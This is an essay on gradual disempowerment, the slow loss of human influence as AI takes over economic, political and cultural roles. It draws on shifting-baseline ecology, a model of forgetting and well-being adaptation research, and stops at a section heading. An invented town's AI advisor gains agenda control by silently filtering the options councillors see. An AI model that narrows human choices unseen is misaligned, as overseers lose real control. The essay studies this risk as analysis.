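# Shifting baselines, adaptive preferences and gradual disempowerment by AI

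## What gradual disempowerment is and why it might go unnoticed

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) named the idea. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with deliberate misuse, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, or with an AI system that turns on its makers and seizes control. The paper describes how people could lose control of their society even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone. Firms, governments and individuals would hand over work and decisions to AI piece by piece, usually for sensible reasons, until they no longer had control.

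A slow loss of influence could be hard to notice for the people living through it. People mostly learn that something has gone wrong because it hurts them or because they remember things being better. In a rich society this loss might not hurt, and those born late in the process would not remember a time when people had more influence. Others might notice the change and prefer it.

### Why institutions serve people at all

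Economies, states and cultures give most people much of what they want, though unevenly and with terrible exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues call this fit "alignment", a word AI researchers more often use for a single AI system, and they begin from the claim that nothing guarantees it. People maintain it partly on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. It also lasts because the economy and the state cannot run without human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people alive, fairly capable and more or less willing.

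"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of a customer who can buy a cup of coffee because somebody pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% of it for over a century. Governments similarly need people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a police officer can refuse an order. Ideologies that ruined their followers also tended to die out, because only people could hold and spread them.

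AI would reduce the dependence first. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the pressure to automate with an invented hammer factory, whose owner has known her workers' families for years and does not want to fire anyone. When a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, she must either do the same or close. States face the same choice when a rival automates its army or its administration.

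People's deliberate steering of institutions weakens next, because much of its force came from institutions' dependence on people. Without wages, households have less to spend, so their purchases have less influence on the market. Strikes achieve nothing when nobody needs the workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits can ignore its voters with little consequence. In remarks to CBS News, Kulveit compares such a government to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for revenue.

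Two further steps make the process harder to reverse. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, as when media companies profit from addictive content, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Fixing a problem in one area also puts strain on another. If a state replaces lost wages with payments out of AI-generated wealth, household incomes recover, but citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such failures to compound until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

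The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on incentives and historical analogy, and it depends on machines outdoing people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that gradual accounts in general assume uninterrupted technological progress. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reads the economist Tyler Cowen as objecting that people will own the AI systems and will therefore control them. He replies that owners will let their systems act unsupervised, because those who insist on supervision will lose to those who don't, and he suggests adding this to the argument as a seventh assumption. The argument does seem to need it, because if owners could keep close control with little disadvantage, the more likely result would be great power in the hands of a few people, which is a serious but different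 problem.

Disempowerment might also start before AI replaces anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people working with AI. If those working with AI win but produce work that fits human values less well, humans begin to lose influence while they still have their jobs.

### Losing influence while living well

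Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while economic statistics look strong. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence over how society is run. In the paper's political example, politicians still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the present law is. Meanwhile, crime has fallen and public services have improved.

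People would notice if disempowerment left them hungry. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because the ordinary signs would all suggest that things were going well, and *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that growth could mask people's loss of influence. The paper is also less certain how bad this would be. It says that relative disempowerment in the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. It describes a culture in which AI makes most of the songs, stories and lessons as "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be far less able to correct its course.

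Comfort might not last, either. thezvi distinguishes the point when people can no longer reverse the change from the later point when they are harmed, and a society could prosper for years between the two. If the comfort did last, whether anything had gone wrong would depend entirely on how much the lost influence matters in itself.

### Why people might not see it

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so pressure in one area undermines defences in another. This explains why people might fail to stop the process but does little to explain why they might fail to notice it. Whether societies would notice and resist is an empirical question.

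One of the paper's two brief remarks on perception is that the importance of human participation "can be hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". Every government on record has depended on human labour, and even the worst needed guards and clerks. It is therefore natural to credit decent government to its visible parts, such as elections and constitutions, which could continue unchanged while the state's dependence on people disappeared.

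The other remark is about measurement. The paper says that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for judging how well they serve people. The usual test is whether people get what they want. But the paper acknowledges that what people want comes partly from the culture around them, and by then AI would be making much of that culture. If people came to want less as they lost influence, the systems would seem to satisfy them as well as ever. The paper does propose indicators that don't rely on people's opinions, such as AI's share of GDP, but we can't tell from such a figure whether a change in who decides is a loss.

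In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US policy research organisation, says that a loss of agency might feel like a convenience or a relief. Each decision to delegate can make good sense on its own, but thousands of them together leave no human deciding anything.

Estimates of how fast gradual disempowerment would happen differ, and the speed affects what could hide it. thezvi cites an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a decline over about thirty years, in which democratic forms survive while power moves to the systems that write the recommendations. If disempowerment took only five to ten years, every adult at the end would remember the beginning, so forgetting between generations could not hide the loss. Something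 faster would have to hide it, such as distraction, habit or a change in what people want.

### A town over sixty years

An invented case helps distinguish these possibilities. A town of 40,000 people has an elected council of fifteen. In the first year, the council buys an AI system to advise it on budgets, planning and contracts. The town's officers still draft their own proposals, and the councillors compare these with the system's recommendations. They reject about a third of the recommendations, and some of those rejections turn out badly.

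By the twentieth year the officers who used to draft the budget are retiring. The council does not replace them, since the system's drafts are better and cost less. By the fortieth year councillors receive three options for every decision, all from the system, and usually take the first. In the sixtieth year they have not rejected a recommendation for eleven years, and no serving councillor has ever written a budget or worked with someone who has. Elections take place on time, the roads are good and local taxes are low. Nobody has concealed anything, and anyone can read the minutes of every meeting in the town archive.

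The voting rules have not changed at all. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe collective decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. In the town, any eight councillors could pass a budget in the first year, and any eight can pass one in the sixtieth. Their model allows for three ways in which people lose ground:

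- humans drop out of decision-making roles, as the drafting officers did;
- AI systems acquire decision-making power of their own, which has not happened in the town;
- AI systems determine which options reach the people who decide.

The last of these, which the paper calls agenda control, is the main way the system influences the town's decisions. If the system discards a fourth site for the new school, the councillors never learn that there was one. A record of how often the council overrides the system would reveal this, but a count of votes would not.

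The council could cancel the contract tomorrow by a simple majority, but it would then have to produce a budget by spring without anyone who knows how. RAND's reasons why a loss of agency could become irreversible include lost expertise, the cost of removing AI from many institutions at once, and the possibility that AI systems in control would not hand power back.

### Four ways to live with the same loss

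Four residents in the sixtieth year illustrate states that are easy to confuse.

The youngest councillor, who is 26, believes councils have always chosen from prepared options. She finds the job absorbing and does not notice any loss.

A shopkeeper knows from his grandfather that the council once drew up its own plans. He does not care who draws them up, as long as someone mends the road. He is aware of the loss and does not mind it, but he is not in favour of the system either and would not have campaigned to bring it in.

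A doctor who has read the old minutes thinks the former council was slow and favored its friends a little too much. She approves of what has happened and can give her reasons, and at every election she supports candidates who promise to keep the system.

A retired councillor, now 88, voted in the twentieth year to let the drafting officers go without replacing them. It seemed an obvious way to save money. She now thinks it was the worst vote of her career, but it can't be undone because nobody is left who could train new officers.

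Everyone but the retired councillor is living with an unregretted loss, meaning a loss of influence that people do not regret because they do not perceive it, approve of it or do not mind it. A survey of satisfaction with the council would probably get much the same answer from all three, but different things might change their minds. An afternoon in the archive could lead the young councillor to indifference, approval or regret. The doctor has already spent an afternoon there, so an objection to her approval has to concern something other than missing facts, perhaps the way she came to hold her view. She may also be right. We can describe the town's loss of influence over its own affairs without deciding whether the town is worse off, which involves, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of disempowerment generally, a judgement about which forms of influence matter.

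The retired councillor's case complicates this further, because she approved forty years earlier. People can pass through several of these states in one life, so someone who has no regrets now may still have them later.

### From one town to a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. It can happen slowly and without anyone noticing.

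The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord wrote the standard definitions of existential catastrophe, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that such an event need not look catastrophic. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a worldwide dictatorship that has become permanent although nobody has evidence that it is permanent. The dictator's subjects may at least know that they live under a dictator, while the young councillor does not know even the equivalent of that.

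*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. One town falls far short of that definition, whatever its residents feel, because it could borrow drafting officers from its neighbours. If every town, ministry and company were in the same position, none would have officers to lend. How could people lose influence on that scale without feeling the loss? And if they never felt it, or came to prefer things that way, would it still count as a catastrophe?

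## How reference points drift within lives and between generations

The youngest councillor in the invented town believes councils have always chosen from prepared options. Ecologists would call her mistake a shifting baseline. Her reference point has moved as the council has changed, so she compares the council with an already reduced version of itself. Most evidence on how people come to make this mistake concerns fish, birds and the weather.

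### Scientists who took depleted seas as normal

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page article in 1995. He argued that fisheries scientists take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. Their successors start work after the stocks have shrunk further, and take that smaller size as normal. Each generation can honestly report a moderate decline while the total loss over a century is enormous. The landscape architect Ian McHarg had an early version of the idea in *Design With Nature* (1969), where he compared the modern landscape with the one ancient people had lived on.

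Pauly was describing experts, so the problem affects well-informed people too. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives an example from the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea where sea life has changed vastly since the early nineteenth century. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set its restoration objectives there using data from the previous ten years, which left out two centuries of loss.

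Experts can avoid the error, though. Most modern stock assessments either include historical catches or reconstruct how depleted a stock already was when good data began. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth looked for the error among people who run UK nature reserves. They found only small effects and concluded that the error may threaten conservation management less than people had thought.

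A related idea, creeping normality, is that people accept a large change when it comes in small steps, although they would have objected to it all at once. Jared Diamond used the idea in *Collapse* (2005) to explain how Easter Islanders could have cut down their last trees. On his account, the forest disappeared over decades, so no single felling looked decisive. Archaeologists dispute much of Diamond's history of the island, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that history. Nor does it require people to forget how things used to be. In the invented town, councillors could have remembered the old drafting office well and still thought no single retirement was worth opposing.

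### Forgetting between generations and within a life

Generational amnesia occurs when young people see the present accurately but do not know how different things were, because nobody has told them or they have not believed it. Personal amnesia affects people who lived through the change. They have forgotten how things were and think they were always much as they are now.

Papworth and colleagues (2009) set out what researchers must show before claiming to have found generational or personal amnesia. For both, the environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with biological data. For generational amnesia, people of all ages must also describe the present correctly but differ, by age or experience, in how they see the past. For personal amnesia, people who describe the present correctly must believe that the past was the same, whatever their age or experience.

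These conditions are demanding because a gap between old and young can have other explanations. For example, older people may remember an abundance that never existed. Researchers can rule that out only with a record of what was there, and for most places no such record goes back far enough.

### Fishers and birdwatchers

The best-known survey comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about sixty years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones did, and four times as many exhausted fishing grounds. Some of the old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the young ones had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people who remembered this were still alive.

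The survey doesn't meet the conditions that Papworth and colleagues later set, because it did not statistically match the fishers' answers with biological data. It shows clearly that the generations had different experiences, but it is weaker evidence about how accurately each generation perceived the change.

Papworth and colleagues asked 50 people in a Yorkshire village about local birds and checked their answers against bird census data. Older residents were more aware than younger ones of how bird numbers had changed over the previous twenty years. But the study covered only one village, and the census data did not go back very far.

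For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked 330 people about ten UK bird species, including the house sparrow, whose numbers in England fell by 70% between 1977 and 2016. Participants ranked the birds they recognised by how common each was at the time of the survey and how common it had been when the participant was 18. The researchers compared these rankings with census data for south-east England going back to 1966.

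Older and younger people ranked today's birds about equally well, but older people were better at ranking the birds of their youth, even though they had to think back further. The estimated effect implies that being 40 years older raises the match with the census by about 0.28, on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. Older people also saw a greater need to protect three declining species. Yet despite their more accurate picture of the past, they were no better than younger people at saying whether each species had become more or less common since they were 18. The volunteers were probably more interested in nature than most people, since the researchers recruited them largely through conservation charities, academics and bird groups.

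*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the broadest review so far. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Of these measures, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of those 64, older people had the higher baseline. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources, mostly fish (22 of 23), and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

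That result is consistent, but it gives little indication of the size of the effect. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each difference whether or not it was statistically significant, and the reported differences between generations ranged from almost nothing to more than 80%. About four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who live off the land or sea. Studies that found no age difference may not have been published. All 73 studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so none tracked whether a population's baseline fell.

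People can also come to defend a lowered baseline. The writer Isabella Tree describes how neighbours reacted when the Knepp estate in Sussex turned its farmland over to nature. The oldest tended to welcome a landscape like that of their youth, while younger people were more critical of losing the farmed landscape they had grown up with. This is an anecdote about one estate, but it suggests that people who never knew the earlier state might oppose restoring it.

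### Getting used to unusual weather

Personal amnesia is harder to study, because asking people what they remember may prompt them to remember it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, instead collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how many posts in each county and week were about the weather, then checked whether people commented less on an unusual temperature if their county had recently had several years of similar temperatures.

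People did comment less, and the change was quick. Unusual cold stopped attracting extra comment after about five years of repetition. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to become unremarkable even faster, though that estimate was less precise.

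People stopped commenting on extreme temperatures even though the temperatures continued to make them feel worse. To test whether people had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years.

The researchers also applied the moving baseline to climate projections for this century under high emissions. The projected warming is very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to what people would be used to by then, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected.

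This happens much faster than one generation replaces another. But people can talk less about something without forgetting it, and many of these Twitter users might have described the older weather correctly if asked. Moore and colleagues also caution that storms, floods and other acute events may be harder to get used to than a shift in average temperature.

### A model of loss and forgetting

A small model helps illustrate when forgetting can keep up with a loss. Its numbers are not measurements of anyone's influence.

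Let x be people's influence, starting at 100 and falling at a constant rate g, so that dx/dt = −gx. Let r be the level of influence they remember as normal, also starting at 100. The remembered level moves towards the actual one at a rate λ:

dr/dt = λ(x − r)

The felt shortfall is (r − x)/r, which is the gap between remembered and actual influence as a share of the remembered level. When λ and g differ, the solution is:

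r = 100 × (λe^(−gt) − ge^(−λt)) / (λ − g)

If λ is larger than g, the second exponential fades faster than the first, and r settles at λ/(λ − g) times x. The felt shortfall then levels off at g/λ, however long the decline continues.

Suppose influence falls by 2% a year and λ is 20% a year. The felt shortfall reaches about 8.5% after ten years and then levels off near 10%. After fifty years people have lost 63% of their influence, but they feel they have lost only a tenth, because they have 37% of the original level and remember 41% as normal.

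If g equals λ, the felt shortfall is gt/(1 + gt), which keeps growing towards 100%. It also keeps growing if g is larger than λ. The table shows what happens when people lose the same 63% at different speeds, with λ held at 20%.

| Years taken to lose 63% | Rate of loss (g) | Level remembered as normal | Felt shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% a year | 41 | 10% |
| 30 | 3.3% a year | 44 | 17% |
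| 10 | 10% a year | 60 | 39% |
| 5 | 20% a year | 74 | 50% |

A λ of 20% means the remembered level lags about five years behind the actual one, which is roughly how long the Twitter users took to get used to unusual cold. We have no strong reason to think people adjust to lost influence at the same speed. If λ were only 5%, a loss of 2% a year would produce a felt shortfall of 34% after fifty years, rising toward 40%.

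### What the speed of AI means for forgetting

Published guesses about the timescale of gradual disempowerment range from five years to about thirty. In the model, people who can perceive their current influence at all would find a loss over five years hard to miss, but could fairly easily miss one over thirty.

Generational turnover could hide very little of a fast loss. Suppose that nobody ever forgets anything, that each person's idea of normal is fixed on entering adulthood, and that one adult in sixty is replaced each year. This gives the population a λ of about 1.7%. If 63% of people's influence disappeared in ten years, the average felt shortfall would be 61%, which is almost the whole loss. If the same loss took fifty years, the average would still be 52%. Behind that average, the oldest would feel most of the loss and the youngest hardly any of it. The young councillor's ignorance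 is therefore plausible if the loss took sixty years, but not if it took only six.

If AI takes over most decisions within a few years, people will feel the loss unless they personally adapt to it. They might forget how they used to work and make decisions, or stop thinking about it. Their reported happiness might also return to its earlier level, which is a different kind of adaptation.

People can feel a loss at first and then gradually get used to it. Suppose influence falls by 63% in five years and then stops falling. The felt shortfall is 50% at the end of the fall but only 12% ten years later, because the remembered level has fallen almost to the actual one. The loss would be obvious to most people for only a fairly short period, and whether they could reverse it would depend on what they did in that period.

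Among other simplifications, the model treats influence as a single quantity that people can perceive, but a councillor who never hears about a fourth site for the school cannot tell that anyone has removed it. The model also assumes a smooth decline. If a town sacks all its drafting officers on one day, people have an event to remember, as they do after a flood. They have no such event if the town leaves the posts empty as officers retire.

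### Seeing decline where there is none

People also make the opposite mistake and see declines that haven't happened. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examined surveys in which people said whether others had become less kind, honest or good. People in at least 60 countries believed that morality was declining, and they had believed it for at least 70 years. But people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality did not fall over the years, as they should have if morality had really been declining.

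Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion of moral decline by two ordinary biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad. The emotions attached to bad memories also fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the past looks better than it was. As this explanation predicts, the illusion shrank, vanished or reversed when people judged those they knew well or the period before their birth.

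People's ratings of their contemporaries could have stayed level even during a real decline if their standards for good behaviour had slipped along with behaviour itself. A shifting baseline and an illusion of decline can therefore produce the same results in a series of opinion surveys, and distinguishing the two requires a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's standards.

For the same reason, an old person's complaint about lost influence isn't enough to establish the loss. The retired councillor might remember a council that argued over every budget because she has forgotten the evenings when everyone voted with the chairman. Soga and Gaston consider this kind of error unlikely to explain most of their results, since nearly all the studies came from places where the environment really was getting worse. It is harder to be sure about influence, because there is usually no equivalent of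 a fish count.

### Records that restore a baseline

In Key West, Florida, charter boats have long displayed the day's catch for a photograph, sometimes on the same board for decades. Loren McClenachan (2009) estimated from these photographs that the average trophy fish weighed about 20 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007. Small snappers had replaced large groupers and sharks, but customers were paying about the same for a trip.

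In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, Pauly (2016) showed Key West photographs from 1956, the 1980s and 2007 in order. He captioned the 1980s "They are still happy and proud". Any single photograph would show satisfied customers with their fish, and the loss becomes visible only when the pictures are compared.

McClenachan's study of the goliath grouper shows why the starting point matters. The number of grouper on display per trip had fallen by 86% before 1979, but the fishery did not close until 1990. Newspaper reports from 1923 onwards suggest that the largest fish were already getting smaller before 1950. Numbers have risen since the closure, so someone who starts counting in 1990 will see a recovery, but McClenachan concluded that the increase was not significant compared with the earlier abundance.

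Records can mislead too. Pauly points out that over-reporting from China long hid a fall in world fish catches that began in the late 1980s. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), which announced the Yorkshire results, includes a warning that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. Records kept by people with no stake in the result are more reliable than either memories or totals that officials have reason to inflate.

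Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about past conditions often has a limited and short-lived effect. Presenting the information differently may help. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a continuous measure, such as a town's average winter temperature over the years, while others saw a yes-or-no measure of the same trend, such as whether the lake froze each winter. The second group judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

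According to Liu and colleagues, yes-or-no data seem to work by making a gradual change look sudden. This is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to use the method, because part of the alarm comes from that illusion, even though the data are accurate.

The invented town could record each year whether the council had rejected any of the system's recommendations. The entries would be yes for decades, then no for eleven years in a row. The young councillor would quickly see the change, which she might miss even if she read sixty years of minutes. But someone has to start the record while the answer is still yes, or at least keep the minutes so that others can reconstruct it. Old documents can be useful long after living memory has gone, as they have been to people reviving languages that nobody spoke any more. The councillor could learn from them that the council once drafted its own budgets,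 but not whether she should want it to do so again.

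## What well-being surveys detect once people have adapted

People can remember a loss accurately and still report being as happy as they were before it. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the return of reported happiness towards its earlier level after a gain or a loss. Governments use survey questions about life satisfaction to find out how people are doing. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that 85% of the OECD countries with a national framework for measuring well-being use such questions. If scores recover after almost any loss, a steady score is weak evidence that people have lost nothing.

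### Lottery winners and accident victims

In hedonic adaptation, people's emotions may respond mostly to changes in their circumstances, so they notice steady conditions less and can attend to whatever is new. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the result to a treadmill, on which people keep walking towards happiness but stay where they are. Set-point theory adds that each person has a usual level of happiness, which depends largely on genes and personality. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* summarises the strongest version, in which people return to that level quickly, completely and inevitably. If that were true, no survey could find that losing influence, or any other change, had a lasting effect on happiness.

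The most famous evidence comes from Brickman and colleagues (1978), who interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' ratings of their present happiness averaged 4.0 and the non-winners' 3.8, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims' ratings averaged about 3.0.

Prati and Senik point out that the accident victims in this study were significantly less happy than the comparison group, though people often cite it as proof that victims become as happy as everyone else. The surprise was only that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale. The study also included so few lottery winners that it could have missed a real benefit from the money. Because the researchers interviewed each person only once, they could not observe anyone's happiness returning to an earlier level.

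Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can show how far people adapt. In *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007), the psychologist Richard Lucas reviewed their results and concluded that some adaptation occurs, but that divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability can have lasting effects. His own evidence on disability came from two national panels that followed 951 people for several years before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) found a greater but still incomplete recovery from disability.

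Researchers disagree about how fully people adapt to some of these events. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2007) analyzed twenty years of German data in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*. They could not rule out full adaptation to divorce or widowhood, but they found little adaptation to unemployment.

Gains can last too. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Similarly, Maike Luhmann and colleagues (2012) combined results from 188 publications and found that most life events affect people's judgements of their lives more strongly and consistently than their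 moods.

### Three ways a score can recover

Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10, loses the use of her legs in an accident and rates her life at 5 a year later. Five years after the accident, her score is 8 again. She may feel as well as she did before it. She may feel worse but use the scale differently, so that her 8 now describes a life she would once have called a 6. Or her priorities may have changed, so that she now judges her life more by her friendships and less by her mountaineering.

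This measurement problem underlies the disability paradox, the finding that many people with serious disabilities rate their lives highly when outsiders expect them to give low ratings. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed people with moderate to serious disabilities and found that 54% called their quality of life good or excellent. The outsiders may be wrong. Whether it is right for anyone to discount such testimony is a separate, moral question.

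Some people seem to feel as good as they did before. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) asked dialysis patients about their mood at moments during the day, rather than about their lives as a whole, and found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people. Mood reports are harder to attribute to changed standards than judgments about a whole life are, although people could also come to use a mood scale differently.

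In other cases the answer is less clear. McClimans and colleagues (2012) discuss a man in the early stages of chemotherapy who enjoyed gardening. When a researcher asked whether he was limited in his hobbies, he answered "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all and had started reading, but he described himself as limited only "a little". He may have found that he liked reading just as much, or he may have stopped counting gardening as something he could expect to do. Residents of a town that has stopped writing its own budgets could answer in the same way once they are used to choosing between prepared ones.

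### Correcting for a scale that moves

Mark Fabian, who studies well-being at the University of Warwick, uses the term "scale norming" for a change in what the points on a scale mean to a person. Analysts usually assume that people use the scale in the same way. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) challenge the usual assumptions in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, using long interviews in which people explain their answers.

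An example from New Zealand concerns wealth, which is easier to check than happiness. The country uses a lottery to choose some of its migrants from Tonga. Stillman and colleagues (2015) asked winners who had moved and applicants who had lost to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the richest. The migrants placed themselves no higher than the applicants who had lost, although they earned considerably more. However, they placed their old life in Tonga 0.75 steps below their present one on the same ladder. They knew they had become richer, but they were now comparing themselves with richer people.

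Prati and Senik use the same kind of comparison to correct satisfaction scores. Let h be someone's underlying satisfaction, measured on the scale she used in the first survey. Let k be how far the worst life she can imagine has moved since then, and let d be how much the range from worst to best has stretched, starting at 1. Her reported score is:

score = (h − k) / d

If a respondent's underlying satisfaction stays at 8 while the worst and best lives she can imagine both improve by 2 points, she reports 6. If her satisfaction and the worst and best lives she can imagine all fall by 2 points, her score does not change.

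Researchers cannot observe h, k or d directly, but they can ask people in one interview how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were five years ago. Both answers should use today's scale, so the difference between them is an estimate of the real change. Researchers can link a series of these estimates to cover decades.

Prati and Senik compared people's ratings of their present and past lives in the United States from 1959 to 2008. Reported satisfaction showed no clear trend after they adjusted for changes in the surveys. Yet in every survey, people rated their life five years earlier below their present life, by about 0.74 points on average. Linking these differences implies that underlying satisfaction at least doubled. In one version of the calculation, it reached 17.2 on a scale that originally ended at 10.

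The correction can also reveal a loss. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But those interviewed in 2023 remembered their earlier lives as much better, and the corrected measure fell by about two points. This is probably the clearest example of why a steady score doesn't prove that nothing has happened.

The American result is less convincing. Prati and Senik acknowledge that a moving scale and real adaptation produce the same series of scores, and that no study has definitively separated the two. Their method also depends on memory. Their earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, used data on more than 60,000 adults and treated a similar gap between remembered and reported satisfaction as a bias in recall. It found that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people exaggerate how much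 theirs have got worse.

The 2026 paper allows for memory error. When Prati and Senik asked Americans to recall their satisfaction from two weeks earlier, the answers were 0.12 points too low on average. They assume that this error is no larger after five years, partly because 557 British people recalled their incomes about as accurately after two years as after one. That is reasonable support, but people may remember incomes quite differently from feelings.

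### Whether satisfaction scores miss lost influence

Well-being surveys seldom measure influence. The Swedish lottery study's questions are fairly typical. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* lists items on satisfaction with health, leisure, personal finances, friends and family, home, neighbourhood and Swedish society. The mental health questions cover feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems. None of the listed items is about having a say in public decisions, and someone could be very satisfied with a society without having any influence over it.

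That omission is not decisive, because a question about life as a whole lets people count whatever matters to them. Unemployment lowers their ratings even though the question does not mention work. Losing a job is also the common experience closest to being replaced by a machine, and people's failure to adapt to unemployment suggests that surveys can detect the loss of a role in society as well as of an income.

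But some of the harm of unemployment comes from being out of work when others are not. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployed people, especially men, suffered less when more of those around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, although they still had no job. Retirement seems to have removed the feeling of falling short of what others expected. If AI replaced nearly all workers, being without work might become as respectable as retirement, and satisfaction scores might recover without people regaining their economic influence.

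People born after such a change would have even less reason to report a loss. The young councillor cannot miss drafting budgets, which she has never done. If she rated her satisfaction today and five years ago, both scores would be for times when councillors no longer drafted them.

The best-known evidence that political influence affects satisfaction comes from Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens much more power than others to propose laws and vote on them. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) compared the reported life satisfaction of about 6,000 residents across the 26 cantons. A one-point increase on their six-point index of direct democracy went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of residents giving the highest score. Foreign residents, who live under the resulting policies but cannot vote, benefited less. Frey and Stutzer took this as a sign that people value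 taking part in decisions as well as getting good ones.

If this is right, it is a serious objection to the idea that satisfaction scores don't reflect whether people have influence. Many Swiss voters have had these rights all their lives, so they have had plenty of time to get used to them. If the effect persisted anyway, that would suggest that people who had never had influence could be less satisfied because they lack it, even if they could not name the cause.

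However, cantons differ in many ways besides their voting rules. Direct democracy is generally stronger in German-speaking cantons, and people in different language groups may answer surveys differently or live differently. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) used newer data, took more account of culture, and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter (2012) also found no robust link with happiness, but they did find one with satisfaction with democracy. The comparison with foreigners is helpful but not conclusive, since foreigners and citizens may want different things from local government.

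Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) used surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. It tended to rise more where people increasingly felt that they had free choice and control over their lives. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effects of cultural differences that stay constant, which the Swiss comparison could not do.

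Rising scores for both freedom and happiness still do not establish that freedom made people happier. The same people answered both questions, so a general rise in optimism could have raised both scores, as could growing wealth or the end of a political crisis. Experiments that put a price on control avoid some of these problems, though on a much smaller scale.

The result is also hard to apply to gradual disempowerment because the question was about control over one's own life. In relative disempowerment, AI systems might give each person more choice of entertainment, travel and work while taking over the decisions that determine what choices exist. People could then feel freer and happier while losing collective influence.

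### Sixty years of scores from the town

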